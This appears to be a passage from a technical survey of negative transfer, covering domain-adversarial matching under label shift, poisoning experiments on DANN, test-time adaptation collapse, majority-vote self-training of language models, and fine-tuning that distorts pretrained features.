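Suppose half the patches at the source hospital contain tumour, compared with 90% at the target, and that training has matched the features exactly. The classifier's decisions depend only on the features, so it labels the same share of patches as tumour at both hospitals. Call that share $q$. It can differ from the true rate only through mistakes, so the source error is at least $|q-0.5|$ and the target error at least $|0.9-q|$. Whatever the value of $q$,

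$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; |q-0.5| + |0.9-q| \;\ge\; 0.4$$

A classifier with no source errors has $q = 0.5$, so it flags 500 of 1,000 target patches. Of those 1,000 patches, 900 contain tumour, so it misses at least 400. Calling every target patch "tumour" would produce only 100 errors. If tumour looks the same at both hospitals, and so does normal tissue, a source-only model with no source errors would have made none at the target either, so matching causes all of the target errors.

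Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general version. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With $Y$ for the labels and $Z$ for the features,

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

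provided that the labels are at least as far apart as the features. For the two hospitals above, with exact matching, this guarantees a total error of only about 0.07, much less than the 0.4 from counting directly. Its advantage is that it also covers partial matching. The guaranteed error grows as the features get closer together, and giving each domain its own feature extractor doesn't avoid it. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features while minimising source error are "fundamentally flawed" when the label mix differs.

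Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on four pairs of digit datasets whose label frequencies differ somewhat. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, but ordinary overfitting to the source would produce a similar curve. Ganin and colleagues had seen a similar slight decline on Office-31. It became much larger when they turned off the domain classifier, so matching was slowing the decline, at least on those images.

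### When matching pairs up the wrong classes

Matching features can still raise target error when the source and target have the same label mix. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. Half the inputs in each domain are positive, and the rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every input correctly, so the joint error is 0.

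Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their feature distributions match exactly. But the source positives lie above ½ and the target positives below it. Any label a classifier gives a point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 1, whereas the joint error was 0 before matching.

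A source-only model might learn the simplest rule that fits the source, "positive above −½". It would label every target input positive and get half of them wrong. After matching, a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong, so negative transfer against the source-only baseline is 50 percentage points.

A different match would have worked. If the feature extractor adds 1 to source inputs as before, but replaces each target input $x$ with $2-x$, both domains again fill the range from 0 to 1, and the positives lie above ½ in both. Source error and divergence can be zero with either match, so nothing in DANN's training objective favours the one that works.

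*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) links this kind of error to lost information. In the bad match, the source input −0.25 (positive) and the target input 1.75 (negative) both become 0.75, so no later step can separate them. The paper describes the resulting error as unobservable and gives examples in which training on the source alone beats feature matching.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, put a number on the damage. Once a network has computed its features, each domain has its own rule for which features go with which label. Let $m$ be the rate at which the two rules disagree, and $D$ the distance between the two feature distributions. Then

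$$|\varepsilon_T(h) - m| \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + D$$

As training pushes the source error and the distance towards zero, the target error approaches $m$. Whether $m$ is close to 0 or to 1 depends on the data, and training doesn't control it.

Mehra and colleagues illustrate this with three simple two-dimensional datasets. In the first, the target follows the source's labelling rule, and matching gives no target errors. In the second, the inputs are the same but the target labels are reversed, and matching gets every target example wrong. The labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are identical in these two cases, so no method that uses only them can do well in both or detect which case it is in. In the third, two sets of features minimise DANN's objective equally well, but one leads to low target error and the other to high, and the available data give no basis for choosing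 between them.

### What poisoned data reveal

Real domains are rarely upside down, so Mehra and colleagues tested whether a small amount of misleading data could have a similar effect on ordinary benchmarks. They added mislabelled digits to the source data, equal in number to 10% of the target dataset. Each false label was one higher than the true one, so a 1 was labelled "2". In one version the mislabelled images came from the source domain, and in another they came from the target. The table shows target accuracy in per cent. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended with colour photographs, and USPS is another set of handwritten digits.

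| | SVHN→MNIST | MNIST→MNIST-M | MNIST→USPS | USPS→MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, clean data | 72.4 | 39.1 | 87.1 | 78.6 |
| DANN, clean data | 78.1 | 76.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| DANN, mislabelled source images added | 70.3 | 70.0 | 93.4 | 92.1 |
| DANN, mislabelled target images added | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so accuracy near zero means the network is wrong in a consistent way. To fit the false labels, it has to place target 1s near source 2s, and feature matching then brings the rest of the two classes together. Mislabelled source images did much less harm because the correctly labelled ones greatly outnumbered them.

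The table has no source-only model trained on the poisoned data, so we can't tell how much of the collapse is due to adaptation. Such a model would also have learned from target images with false labels, and might have done very badly too. The attack requires someone who knows the true target labels and falsifies them systematically. The attack shows that DANN can match the wrong classes throughout a dataset, but not how often this happens by accident.

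In another version of the attack, the added pictures were source images with a faint target image blended in. On MNIST→MNIST-M, blending in 10% of a target image cut DANN's accuracy from 76.2% to 7.2%.

In the same experiments, one method did worse than the source-only model even without poisoned data. It matches domains by training on extra tasks, such as guessing how far an image has been rotated, and scored 66.9% on clean SVHN→MNIST, 5.5 points below the source-only model. The paper reports this result, but its main text is about poisoning and doesn't discuss it.

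### Classes missing from one domain

A missing class is an extreme case of a different label mix, because its frequency in the target is zero. *Multi-Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, the paper that removed six of the 31 Office-31 categories from the target, makes it possible to compare results with and without the removal. Its unadapted baseline is AlexNet, an image network pretrained on a large general collection and then trained on the source. RevGrad is another name for DANN, and MADA is the paper's own method. Accuracies are in per cent, with A for Amazon, W for Webcam and D for DSLR:

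| Target classes | Method | A→W | D→W | W→D | A→D | D→A | W→A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | AlexNet | 60.6 | 95.4 | 99.0 | 64.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 68.8 |
| All 31 | RevGrad | 73.0 | 96.4 | 99.2 | 72.3 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 74.1 |
| 25 | AlexNet | 58.2 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 60.4 | 49.8 | 47.3 | 68.4 |
| 25 | RevGrad | 65.1 | 91.7 | 97.1 | 60.6 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 66.6 |
| 25 | MADA | 70.8 | 96.6 | 99.5 | 69.6 | 51.4 | 54.2 | 73.7 |

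RevGrad beats the unadapted network on every pair when all 31 classes are present, but does worse on four of the six pairs when six classes are missing. The largest gap is 7.7 points, on D→A. The paper took its 31-class RevGrad figures from earlier work, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

Matching features is likely to lower target accuracy when some source classes are missing from the target. If all the source classes were equally common, the six missing ones would make up about 19% of the source images. Exact matching would then give about 19% of the target images the features of those classes, and a classifier with no source errors would mislabel all of them. RevGrad loses less accuracy than this, probably because it never matches the features exactly.

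Target error can also rise when the training data include labelled target examples for only some classes. Banatt, Rajendran and Packer (2023) showed this with coloured digits in *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training*. A network trained on red digits from 5 to 9 classified green digits from 5 to 9 with 97.2% accuracy. The researchers then added green digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, and accuracy on the green 5s to 9s fell to zero. Every green digit in the combined data was 4 or lower, so the network had learned to rule out higher digits for green images.

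On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adding labelled target images of three classes also reduced accuracy on the other four for all twelve source-target pairs. With photographs as the source and sketches as the target, accuracy on those four fell from 65.4% to 0.4%. On VLCS, a benchmark built from four photograph collections, accuracy fell for eleven of twelve pairs.

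The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because a network trained only on source images of four classes effectively picks from four classes, while the network with the added data picks from seven. But the extra classes alone don't explain the drop in accuracy. When Banatt and colleagues took the three extra classes from a domain other than the target, accuracy mostly stayed close to the baseline. When they added target examples of the original four classes alongside those of the extra three, the drop began to shrink once the added examples reached roughly 5–20% of the number of source examples.

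Feature matching isn't the cause here, since most of the networks didn't use it. It might even reduce the loss, because the shortcut depends on recognising the domain. Banatt and colleagues tried CDANN, a relative of DANN, on the twelve PACS pairs. Compared with ordinary training, it made the loss smaller on nine pairs and larger on three, but didn't eliminate it on any. The images from the two domains belonged to different classes, so making their features alike would also have made the classes harder to tell apart.

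### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to match features class by class. MADA replaces DANN's single domain classifier with one for each class. It weights each image's contribution to each classifier by the network's predicted probability for that class, so an image with an 80% predicted probability of being a mug counts mostly towards matching mugs. With six classes missing, MADA beat the unadapted network on all six Office-31 pairs. But this works only if the network's initial predictions for target images are mostly right, because a mug misclassified as a bottle gets matched with bottles.

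In the poisoning experiments, CDAN, which gives its domain classifier the network's label predictions along with the features, withstood poisoning on one task but failed on another. On MNIST→USPS, with 30% of a target image blended into each poisoned picture, it still scored 88.7%, against 39.3% for DANN. Mehra and colleagues attribute this to correct label predictions, which kept the classes properly matched. On MNIST→MNIST-M, where blending in 10% was enough to ruin the predictions, CDAN fell to 7.4%, about as low as DANN.

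Reweighting deals with label shift more directly. The weights that Castro and colleagues describe would raise the source's tumour share from 50% to the target's 90%, removing the conflict between matching and accuracy. IW-DAN adds such weights to DANN. In the clean Office-31 results that Mehra and colleagues report, it beats DANN on all six pairs, by 0.2 to 3.7 points.

The difficulty is finding out the 90% without target labels. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of normal patches at the source. If it flags 82% of target patches, the target tumour rate $r$ should satisfy $0.9r + 0.1(1-r) = 0.82$, which gives $r = 0.9$. This assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same at both hospitals. If a different stain means that it catches only 70% of the target's tumours, it flags 64% of patches, and the same calculation gives 67.5%. The weights are then wrong,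 and nothing in the unlabelled data reveals the mistake. (Wang's discriminator gate also reweights source examples, but it needs target labels to work well.)

Partial adaptation is meant for targets that contain only some of the source's classes. "Partial Adversarial Domain Adaptation" (2018) averages the network's predictions over all the target images and gives less weight to source classes that the network rarely predicts. The method assumes that the target has no classes of its own and that a rarely predicted class is absent from the target. However, the network may also rarely predict a class that is present but uncommon or hard to recognise. A rare type of tumour could be either, and the method would then give less weight to the source examples that the network most needs.

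Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Transfer via Reducing Environmental Disagreement*, attribute negative transfer to background cues. In their example, photographs taken in the wild usually show birds in the sky and monkeys in trees, whereas in a zoo the birds are in the trees and the monkeys are on grass or in enclosures. A model that relies on the surroundings will take zoo birds for monkeys. Sun and colleagues divide the features into causal ones, which belong to the animal, and environmental ones, which only tend to accompany it. In their version of the theorem, the following term takes the place of the joint error:

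$$(1-c)\,\big(1-\mathrm{tr}(M)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the labelling that depends on causal features. Each entry of the table $M$ gives the probability that source-style and target-style environmental cues suggest a particular pair of classes for a target image. The diagonal entries cover the cases where both suggest the same class, and they sum to $\mathrm{tr}(M)$. If the cues agree on 30% of target images and the environment accounts for 40% of the labelling, the term is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

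Sun and colleagues' method, RED, trains one extractor for causal features and a separate environmental extractor for each domain. Each environmental extractor learns features that help classification in its own domain and hinder it in the other. RED then estimates $M$ from a shared classifier's predictions and trains the network to reduce the disagreement. They report that RED beats every method they compared it with on Office-31, Office-Home and DomainNet.

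RED has an advantage over methods that ignore the joint error because it tries to estimate part of that error. But it bases the estimate on the network's predictions rather than true target labels, and the theory assumes that causal features have the same label in both domains. This assumption is reasonable for Office-31, where a mug is labelled as a mug in every domain. It fails under concept shift, such as when two hospitals use different size thresholds for labelling something a tumour.

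## How models that learn from their own predictions reinforce their errors

Some remedies for bad matching, such as MADA, depend on the network's own predictions for target images. Other methods skip the matching and train the network directly on its predictions. Without target labels to correct the mistakes, this training can make the network more confident but less accurate.

### Two losses that need no labels

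Suppose a tumour classifier gives an unlabelled patch an 80% probability of containing tumour. With "tumour" as the pseudo-label, the program adjusts the network to lower the usual training loss. If $\hat{y}$ is the most probable class and $p_{\hat{y}}$ its predicted probability, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pseudo}} = -\log p_{\hat{y}}$$

With natural logarithms, the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.11 as the predicted probability of tumour rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so training to reduce the loss makes the classifier more confident that the patch is tumour.

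Entropy minimisation has the same aim but doesn't assign a label. It lowers the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes $c$:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction, 0.50 for 80–20, and 0 when the classifier is certain.

Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation both favour whichever class is already ahead, but pseudo-labelling has the most effect on predictions for the images the classifier is least sure about, while entropy minimisation hardly changes those predictions. Let $p$ be the leading class's probability and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. One training step raises $z$ in proportion to $1-p$ under pseudo-labelling and to $p(1-p)z$ under entropy minimisation. At $p = 0.55$, these values are 0.45 and 0.05. At $p = 0.8$, they are 0.20 and 0.22.

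Neither formula uses the true label. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) point out in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* that swapping the class probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged, so "80% tumour" and "80% normal" get the same score. Both losses work only if confident predictions are usually right. That often holds on source data, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that confidence no longer reliably indicates accuracy when the data change.

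### Two clusters with different starting accuracy

A training step on one patch also changes the network's predictions for similar patches. Repeated steps tend to bring a cluster of similar patches to a single answer, usually the one that most of them had at the start. Consider an invented target of 100 normal patches and 100 tumour patches with an unfamiliar dark stain:

| Cluster | Called "normal" before | Accuracy before | Called "normal" after | Accuracy after |
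|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patches | 80 | 80% | 100 | 100% |
| Dark tumour patches | 70 | 30% | 100 | 0% |
| Both | 150 | 55% | 200 | 50% |

The classifier now labels everything normal, so it misses every tumour. It scores 5 points below the source-only baseline, yet it is more confident than before. An engineer without target labels can see the higher confidence but not the errors.

This outcome depends on whether the right answer is the most common prediction within each cluster, not on the starting average of 55%. If both clusters had started at 55%, both would have ended at 100%. With more than two classes, the right answer can be the most common with less than half the predictions. Among ten classes, a cluster that starts at 30% would still reach 100% if its errors were spread evenly over the other nine.

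*The Rich Get Richer* (2021) reports the same pattern, in theory and in experiments, for semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Accuracy rose for groups that started with high accuracy and fell for those that started with low accuracy.

A recent test on CLIP comes close to the invented example. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, applied Tent, the standard entropy-minimisation method, to three collections of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. The table groups the damage into four types and gives accuracy in per cent:

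| Collection | Model | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Unadapted | 44.7 | 63.6 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Tent | 24.0 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 64.3 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Unadapted | 22.1 | 38.4 | 49.2 | 30.0 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Tent | 8.1 | 41.9 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 38.0 |
| ImageNet-C | Unadapted | 11.9 | 21.4 | 38.1 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| ImageNet-C | Tent | 6.1 | 23.9 | 39.0 | 26.9 | 25.2 |

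Noisy images had the lowest starting accuracy in all three collections, and Tent cut it by about half or more, even though average accuracy rose in each collection. Starting accuracy isn't the only factor, since images with digital damage started with lower accuracy than blurred images in both CIFAR collections but gained more.

### Why entropy minimisation helps before it hurts

The two-cluster example assumes that the clusters stay fixed, but training also changes the features that define them. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found that this has a large effect. They ran Tent on noisy ImageNet photographs and measured its accuracy on other photographs with the same noise. Accuracy rose by 12.4 points. When they removed every training image that the model had classified correctly at the start, 45% of the set, accuracy still rose by 10.5 points. Even when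 they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

Training did more than harden the initial predictions, since a set made up entirely of mistakes did not ruin the model. To find out what else was happening, the team followed the features of ResNet-50, a standard image network, over 50,000 training steps. Accuracy rose at first and later fell, and in both phases the features almost always formed tighter clusters. The clusters stayed close to the features of clean training images from the matching classes while accuracy rose, then drifted away as it fell. Datasets with more drift lost more accuracy (a correlation of −0.79).

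Early training can therefore correct mistakes by undoing some of the noise's effect on the features. The correlation doesn't prove that drift causes the later losses, but it is consistent with that explanation. The turning point came at a different step for each dataset, so no fixed number of steps is safe.

A user who has only the adapted model and the target images can't measure the drift, because that requires the training data. Press and colleagues propose estimating the original model's accuracy by counting how many predictions change during adaptation, with more weight on those that were confident at first. Their estimates were off by 5.75 points on average over 23 datasets. A user can use this method to spot a poor starting point, but not to confirm that adaptation helped, because it doesn't estimate the adapted model's accuracy.

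### Small batches and skewed labels

Test-time adaptation applies these ideas while the model is in use. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean $m$ from each feature $v$, divide by a standard deviation $s$, and then rescale the result with learned weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$v' = \gamma\,\frac{v - m}{s} + \beta$$

In ordinary use, $m$ and $s$ come from the training data. The simplest test-time method recalculates them from each incoming batch, which can cancel a uniform change such as a darker stain. Tent does this too, but after each batch it also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy of the predictions, so the model is slightly different when it processes the next batch.

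Recalculating the mean from a few images adds random error. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, work out when the correction is worth that error in a simple case. Suppose normal patches get scores around −2 and tumour patches around +2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier calls anything above 0 tumour. A new scanner adds a constant to every score, and the adaptation method moves the threshold to the mean score of $n$ target patches. For equally common classes and reasonably large $n$, this lowers the error only if the constant is bigger than about

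$$\frac{\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{2.24}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 16 patches, the source-only model does better than the adapted model unless the scanner shifts the scores by at least about 0.56. With 64 patches, the threshold is about 0.28.

A skewed label mix causes a different problem, which larger batches don't solve. Suppose the scanner is unchanged but 90% of the target patches contain tumour. The mean score is then 1.6, and moving the threshold there makes the classifier miss 34% of tumours, compared with 2% at the original threshold. Recentring treats the shift in the mean as a change in the images, although it comes from the label mix. Jhawar and Wang prove that recentring always increases the error in this model when only the label mix has changed.

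Real networks have similar problems. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten adaptation algorithms in one benchmark, because inconsistent settings had made earlier results hard to assess. Jhawar and Wang cite it and three other studies as evidence that the benefit of adaptation can change or even reverse when batches are small, classes are unbalanced, similar images arrive together, or settings are chosen in a realistic way.

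The label mix can be balanced overall and still be skewed within each batch. If a laboratory scans all its tumour slides in the morning, the morning batches contain little else, and normalisation subtracts some of the features that mark tumour. Jhawar and Wang tested the effect of order by presenting the same images both randomly and with similar labels tending to arrive together. They compared five options: leaving the model unchanged, recalculating the normalisation statistics, and three methods that also update weights. The best option differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs of streams on CIFAR-100-C, and in 33 of 36 on a version of DomainNet.

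Leaving the model unadapted worked best in about half of the streams tested. Many of those streams were designed to be difficult, so we can't infer from this figure how often adaptation fails in ordinary use.

### Long streams

Errors in the weights carry over from batch to batch, unlike errors in the statistics. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that existing tests were too short to reveal the consequences. They built a benchmark, CCC, in which each run has 7.5 million damaged ImageNet photographs, ten times as many as the usual test. Each image has two kinds of damage, and one fades as the other grows from one image to the next. The team used three levels of difficulty, with nine runs at each, and kept the difficulty constant within each run so that a fall in accuracy would reflect the adaptation and not harder images.

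They call a model "collapsed" once its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model, which is negative transfer against the source-only baseline. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Older, shorter test | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
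| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA, which trains only on confident and varied predictions, did very well on the shorter test but collapsed on CCC-Medium. CoTTA collapsed at all three levels, even though it includes a safeguard against collapse. The statistics-only method didn't collapse at any level, because it starts fresh with each batch.

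RDumb, the paper's own baseline, trains with ETA's loss but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. Resetting the weights raised accuracy on CCC-Medium from 1.1% to 38.9%, and none of the more elaborate methods had a better average. EATA came closest, but with a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

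### Collapse in newer models

Stronger pretrained models have not removed the problem. Kang and Guo tried Tent on seven image-text models with different designs and training data. Six of them collapsed on at least some kinds of damage in CIFAR-10-C, meaning that more than half of a model's predictions went to one of the ten classes. In those cases, the favoured class received between 61% and 96% of predictions on average, depending on the model. The accuracy of EVA-CLIP, one of the stronger models, fell from 73.8% to 44.2% on the kinds of damage where it collapsed. The streams were short because the researchers reset the model before each new kind of damage.

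Kang and Guo trace the collapse to the image features. These models classify an image by comparing its features with those of each class name. Noise makes the features of different images more alike, so many of them tend to match the same class name most closely. Entropy minimisation then strengthens that class's lead. If every image in a batch has the same top class and the average entropy is $L$, the class's average probability is at least $e^{-L}$. Reducing $L$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises this minimum from 61% to 90%. *CLIPTTA* (2025) instead attributes the collapse to a conflict between the entropy loss, which suits ordinary classifiers, and the way CLIP learned to match images with text. Both explanations may be true.

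Language models can also train on their own answers. The model answers an unlabelled maths question many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that agree with it. *First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT* (2025) explains why this can work on a question with two possible answers. If each attempt has a better than even chance of being right, a majority vote is right more often than a single attempt. With eleven independent attempts, the vote is right about 75% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

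*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that this training converges on the answer that led at the start, provided that answer keeps its lead and each update makes it more likely. The two-cluster rule then applies to each question separately. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained on the AIME25 competition problems, where almost all of the majority answers were wrong. The model's agreement with itself rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero.

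A stronger model would start with correct majority answers on more of those problems. But *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty, so stronger models may well have the same trouble with harder problems.

### Confidence filters

One common safeguard is to train only on predictions that pass a confidence test. ETA skips an image if the prediction's entropy is above a fixed limit, or if the prediction is too similar to the running average of earlier ones. ETA's collapse on CCC-Medium shows that this filtering isn't enough on a long stream.

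SAR combines a filter with other measures to stabilise training. Kang and Guo found that it raised CLIP's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 61.2% to 67.4%, but on another image-text model, ConvNeXt-CLIP, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 11.9%. They used each method's published settings without adjusting them for the new model. Better settings might have prevented the fall, but a user without target labels would struggle to find them.

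Filters also tend to be least reliable on the inputs where they could help most. Sukumar and Thayasiyam studied methods that make 64 random crops of an image, keep those with the most confident predictions and average those predictions. Over all images, the model was more confident in a correct prediction than in an incorrect one about 79% of the time. They then looked at the images that a better choice of crops could correct, where the overall average was wrong but at least one crop gave the right answer. The figure for these images was 50%, no better than chance. Choosing crops by confidence got 20% of them right and choosing at random got 17%, while a perfect choice would have got 84%.

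Some training rules for language models make weak majorities especially dangerous. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, scales each reward by how much the rewards vary among attempts at the same question. If a share $f$ of the attempts gives the most common answer, each of those attempts gets a boost of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. An answer with 20% of the votes gets a boost of 2 per attempt, while an answer with 80% gets 0.5. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes skipping the reward unless one answer is clearly ahead. This removes the weak majorities but still rewards wrong answers that have strong majorities.

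Detecting those errors requires information from outside the model. *Tool Verification* gives more weight to answers that an external tool has checked. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtained true answers for some of the questions where the vote was wrong, which greatly reduced collapse. However, its best rule for choosing those questions already used the true answers, so the experiment shows how much labels could help but not how to choose which questions to label.

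### Slow teachers

Another safeguard uses two copies of the network. The "student" learns from each batch, and the "teacher" supplies the predictions it learns from. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, by the rule

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

with $\beta$ typically set to 0.999. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the normalisation layers.) The averaging smooths out individual bad updates, but the original model's direct share of the teacher after $n$ steps is $\beta^n$, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. With $\beta = 0.9999$ the same decline takes ten times as long. As the teacher absorbs the student's errors, it gives worse predictions, and the student learns more errors from them.

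*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested how long the protection lasts, using only the part of CoTTA that trains the student to agree with the teacher. On ImageNet-C at its usual length, this raised accuracy from 18.0% without adaptation to 27.3%. Over 20 repeats of the stream, average accuracy was 7.9%.

They then tested four complete teacher-student methods on five long benchmarks, with batches of 10 and 64 images. In 21 of the 40 combinations, accuracy was at least a point below the unadapted model's. To stop the teacher's mistakes from building up, they freeze it at its original weights ($\beta = 1$). The student can still learn from it because the two receive differently altered copies of each image. With frozen teachers, accuracy was at least a point below the unadapted model's in only three combinations, all with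 batches of 10.

Freezing the teacher also limits how much the student can improve. On the long ImageNet-C stream, with batches of 64, CoTTA scored 52.8% with a slow teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. A user who knew the stream would end there should choose the slow teacher. But in a separate test with 100 repetitions, even the slower teacher with $\beta = 0.9999$ ended up far below the frozen one.

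### Resets

Periodic resets limit how long errors in the weights can build up, but they also discard useful adaptation, which may lower accuracy. When Sójka and colleagues ran the long ImageNet-C stream with batches of 64, RDumb scored 41.7% and EATA, which never resets, scored 43.3%. The best interval depends on how soon a given stream starts to harm the model, which is hard to judge without labels. Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, found that only one method, which resets at every step, maintained its performance when they chose settings without labels.

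Resets can't repair errors that arise within a single batch. On the long DomainNet stream in Sójka and colleagues' tests, RDumb beat the unadapted model by 59.0% to 54.7% with batches of 64. With batches of 10, it scored 51.5%, worse than no adaptation. The statistics-only method scored lower still, at 49.6%, so the loss probably comes from estimating the normalisation statistics from only ten images at a time. Restoring the original weights doesn't fix those estimates, because the next batch is just as small.

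## When fine-tuning or further pretraining harms large pretrained models

A hospital that wants a language model for medical questions would usually adapt a large general model rather than train one from scratch. Engineers can fine-tune the model on labelled examples, such as exam questions with answers, or pretrain it further on unlabelled text, such as medical papers, where it usually learns to predict missing or upcoming words. Both methods change weights that already hold useful knowledge, so both can make the model worse.

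### The baseline, and how forgetting differs

The baseline for these models is the base model before adaptation, the equivalent here of the source-only model. A language model's accuracy also depends on the wording and layout of the prompt, so researchers have to prompt each model with equal care. If they then fine-tune the medical model on labelled questions, they have to fine-tune the base model on the same questions. Comparing a medical model with another company's general model may help a buyer choose, but it can't show whether the medical training helped.

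Negative transfer is a loss on the intended target, whereas forgetting is a loss on something else the model could already do. Suppose medical training raises a model's score on medical questions from 60% to 65% and lowers its score on legal questions from 70% to 50%. That is forgetting, but not negative transfer. If the medical score instead falls from 60% to 55% and the legal score stays at 70%, the training has caused negative transfer without forgetting.

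Forgetting can also cause negative transfer when the target task needs an ability that the model has lost. For example, a model that no longer replies with a single letter when asked to will fail a multiple-choice medical exam, regardless of its medical knowledge.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) identifies one way fine-tuning does damage. A pretrained image network usually has no output layer for the new task, so engineers add one with random weights. They can then train only that layer (linear probing) or the whole network at once.

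A simplified version of the paper's example, with invented numbers, shows the difference. Each input is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the right answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The model combines the inputs into one feature and multiplies it by an output weight $v$:

$$\text{output} = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

The pretrained feature is already ideal, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and $v$ starts at 0. Every training input has $x_2 = 0$. One such input is (1, 0), for which the correct output is 2.

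Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and raises $v$ to 2, which gives the right answer for every possible input. Full fine-tuning raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2. With very small training steps, this happens at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$. $b_2$ stays at 1, because the training inputs carry no information about it. The fine-tuned model gives the right answer for (1, 0), but for (0, 1) it gives 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early wouldn't help, because $v$ never gets above 1.25.

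The remedy is to train the output layer first and then the whole network. In the example, the second stage starts with $v = 2$ and no training error, so it changes nothing. Real pretrained features are imperfect, so the second stage can improve them without changing them much.

Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that, in two-layer linear networks, full fine-tuning has a much larger error on new data than linear probing when the pretrained features are good and the new data vary in directions the training data never covered. They then tested image networks. The first column below gives average accuracy across six datasets on test images like the training ones. The second gives average accuracy across ten test sets that differ from the training data. The third gives accuracy on one of those ten, in which a network trained on DomainNet sketches classifies photographs, clip art and paintings.

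| Training | Similar images | Different images | From sketches to other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Output layer first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 |

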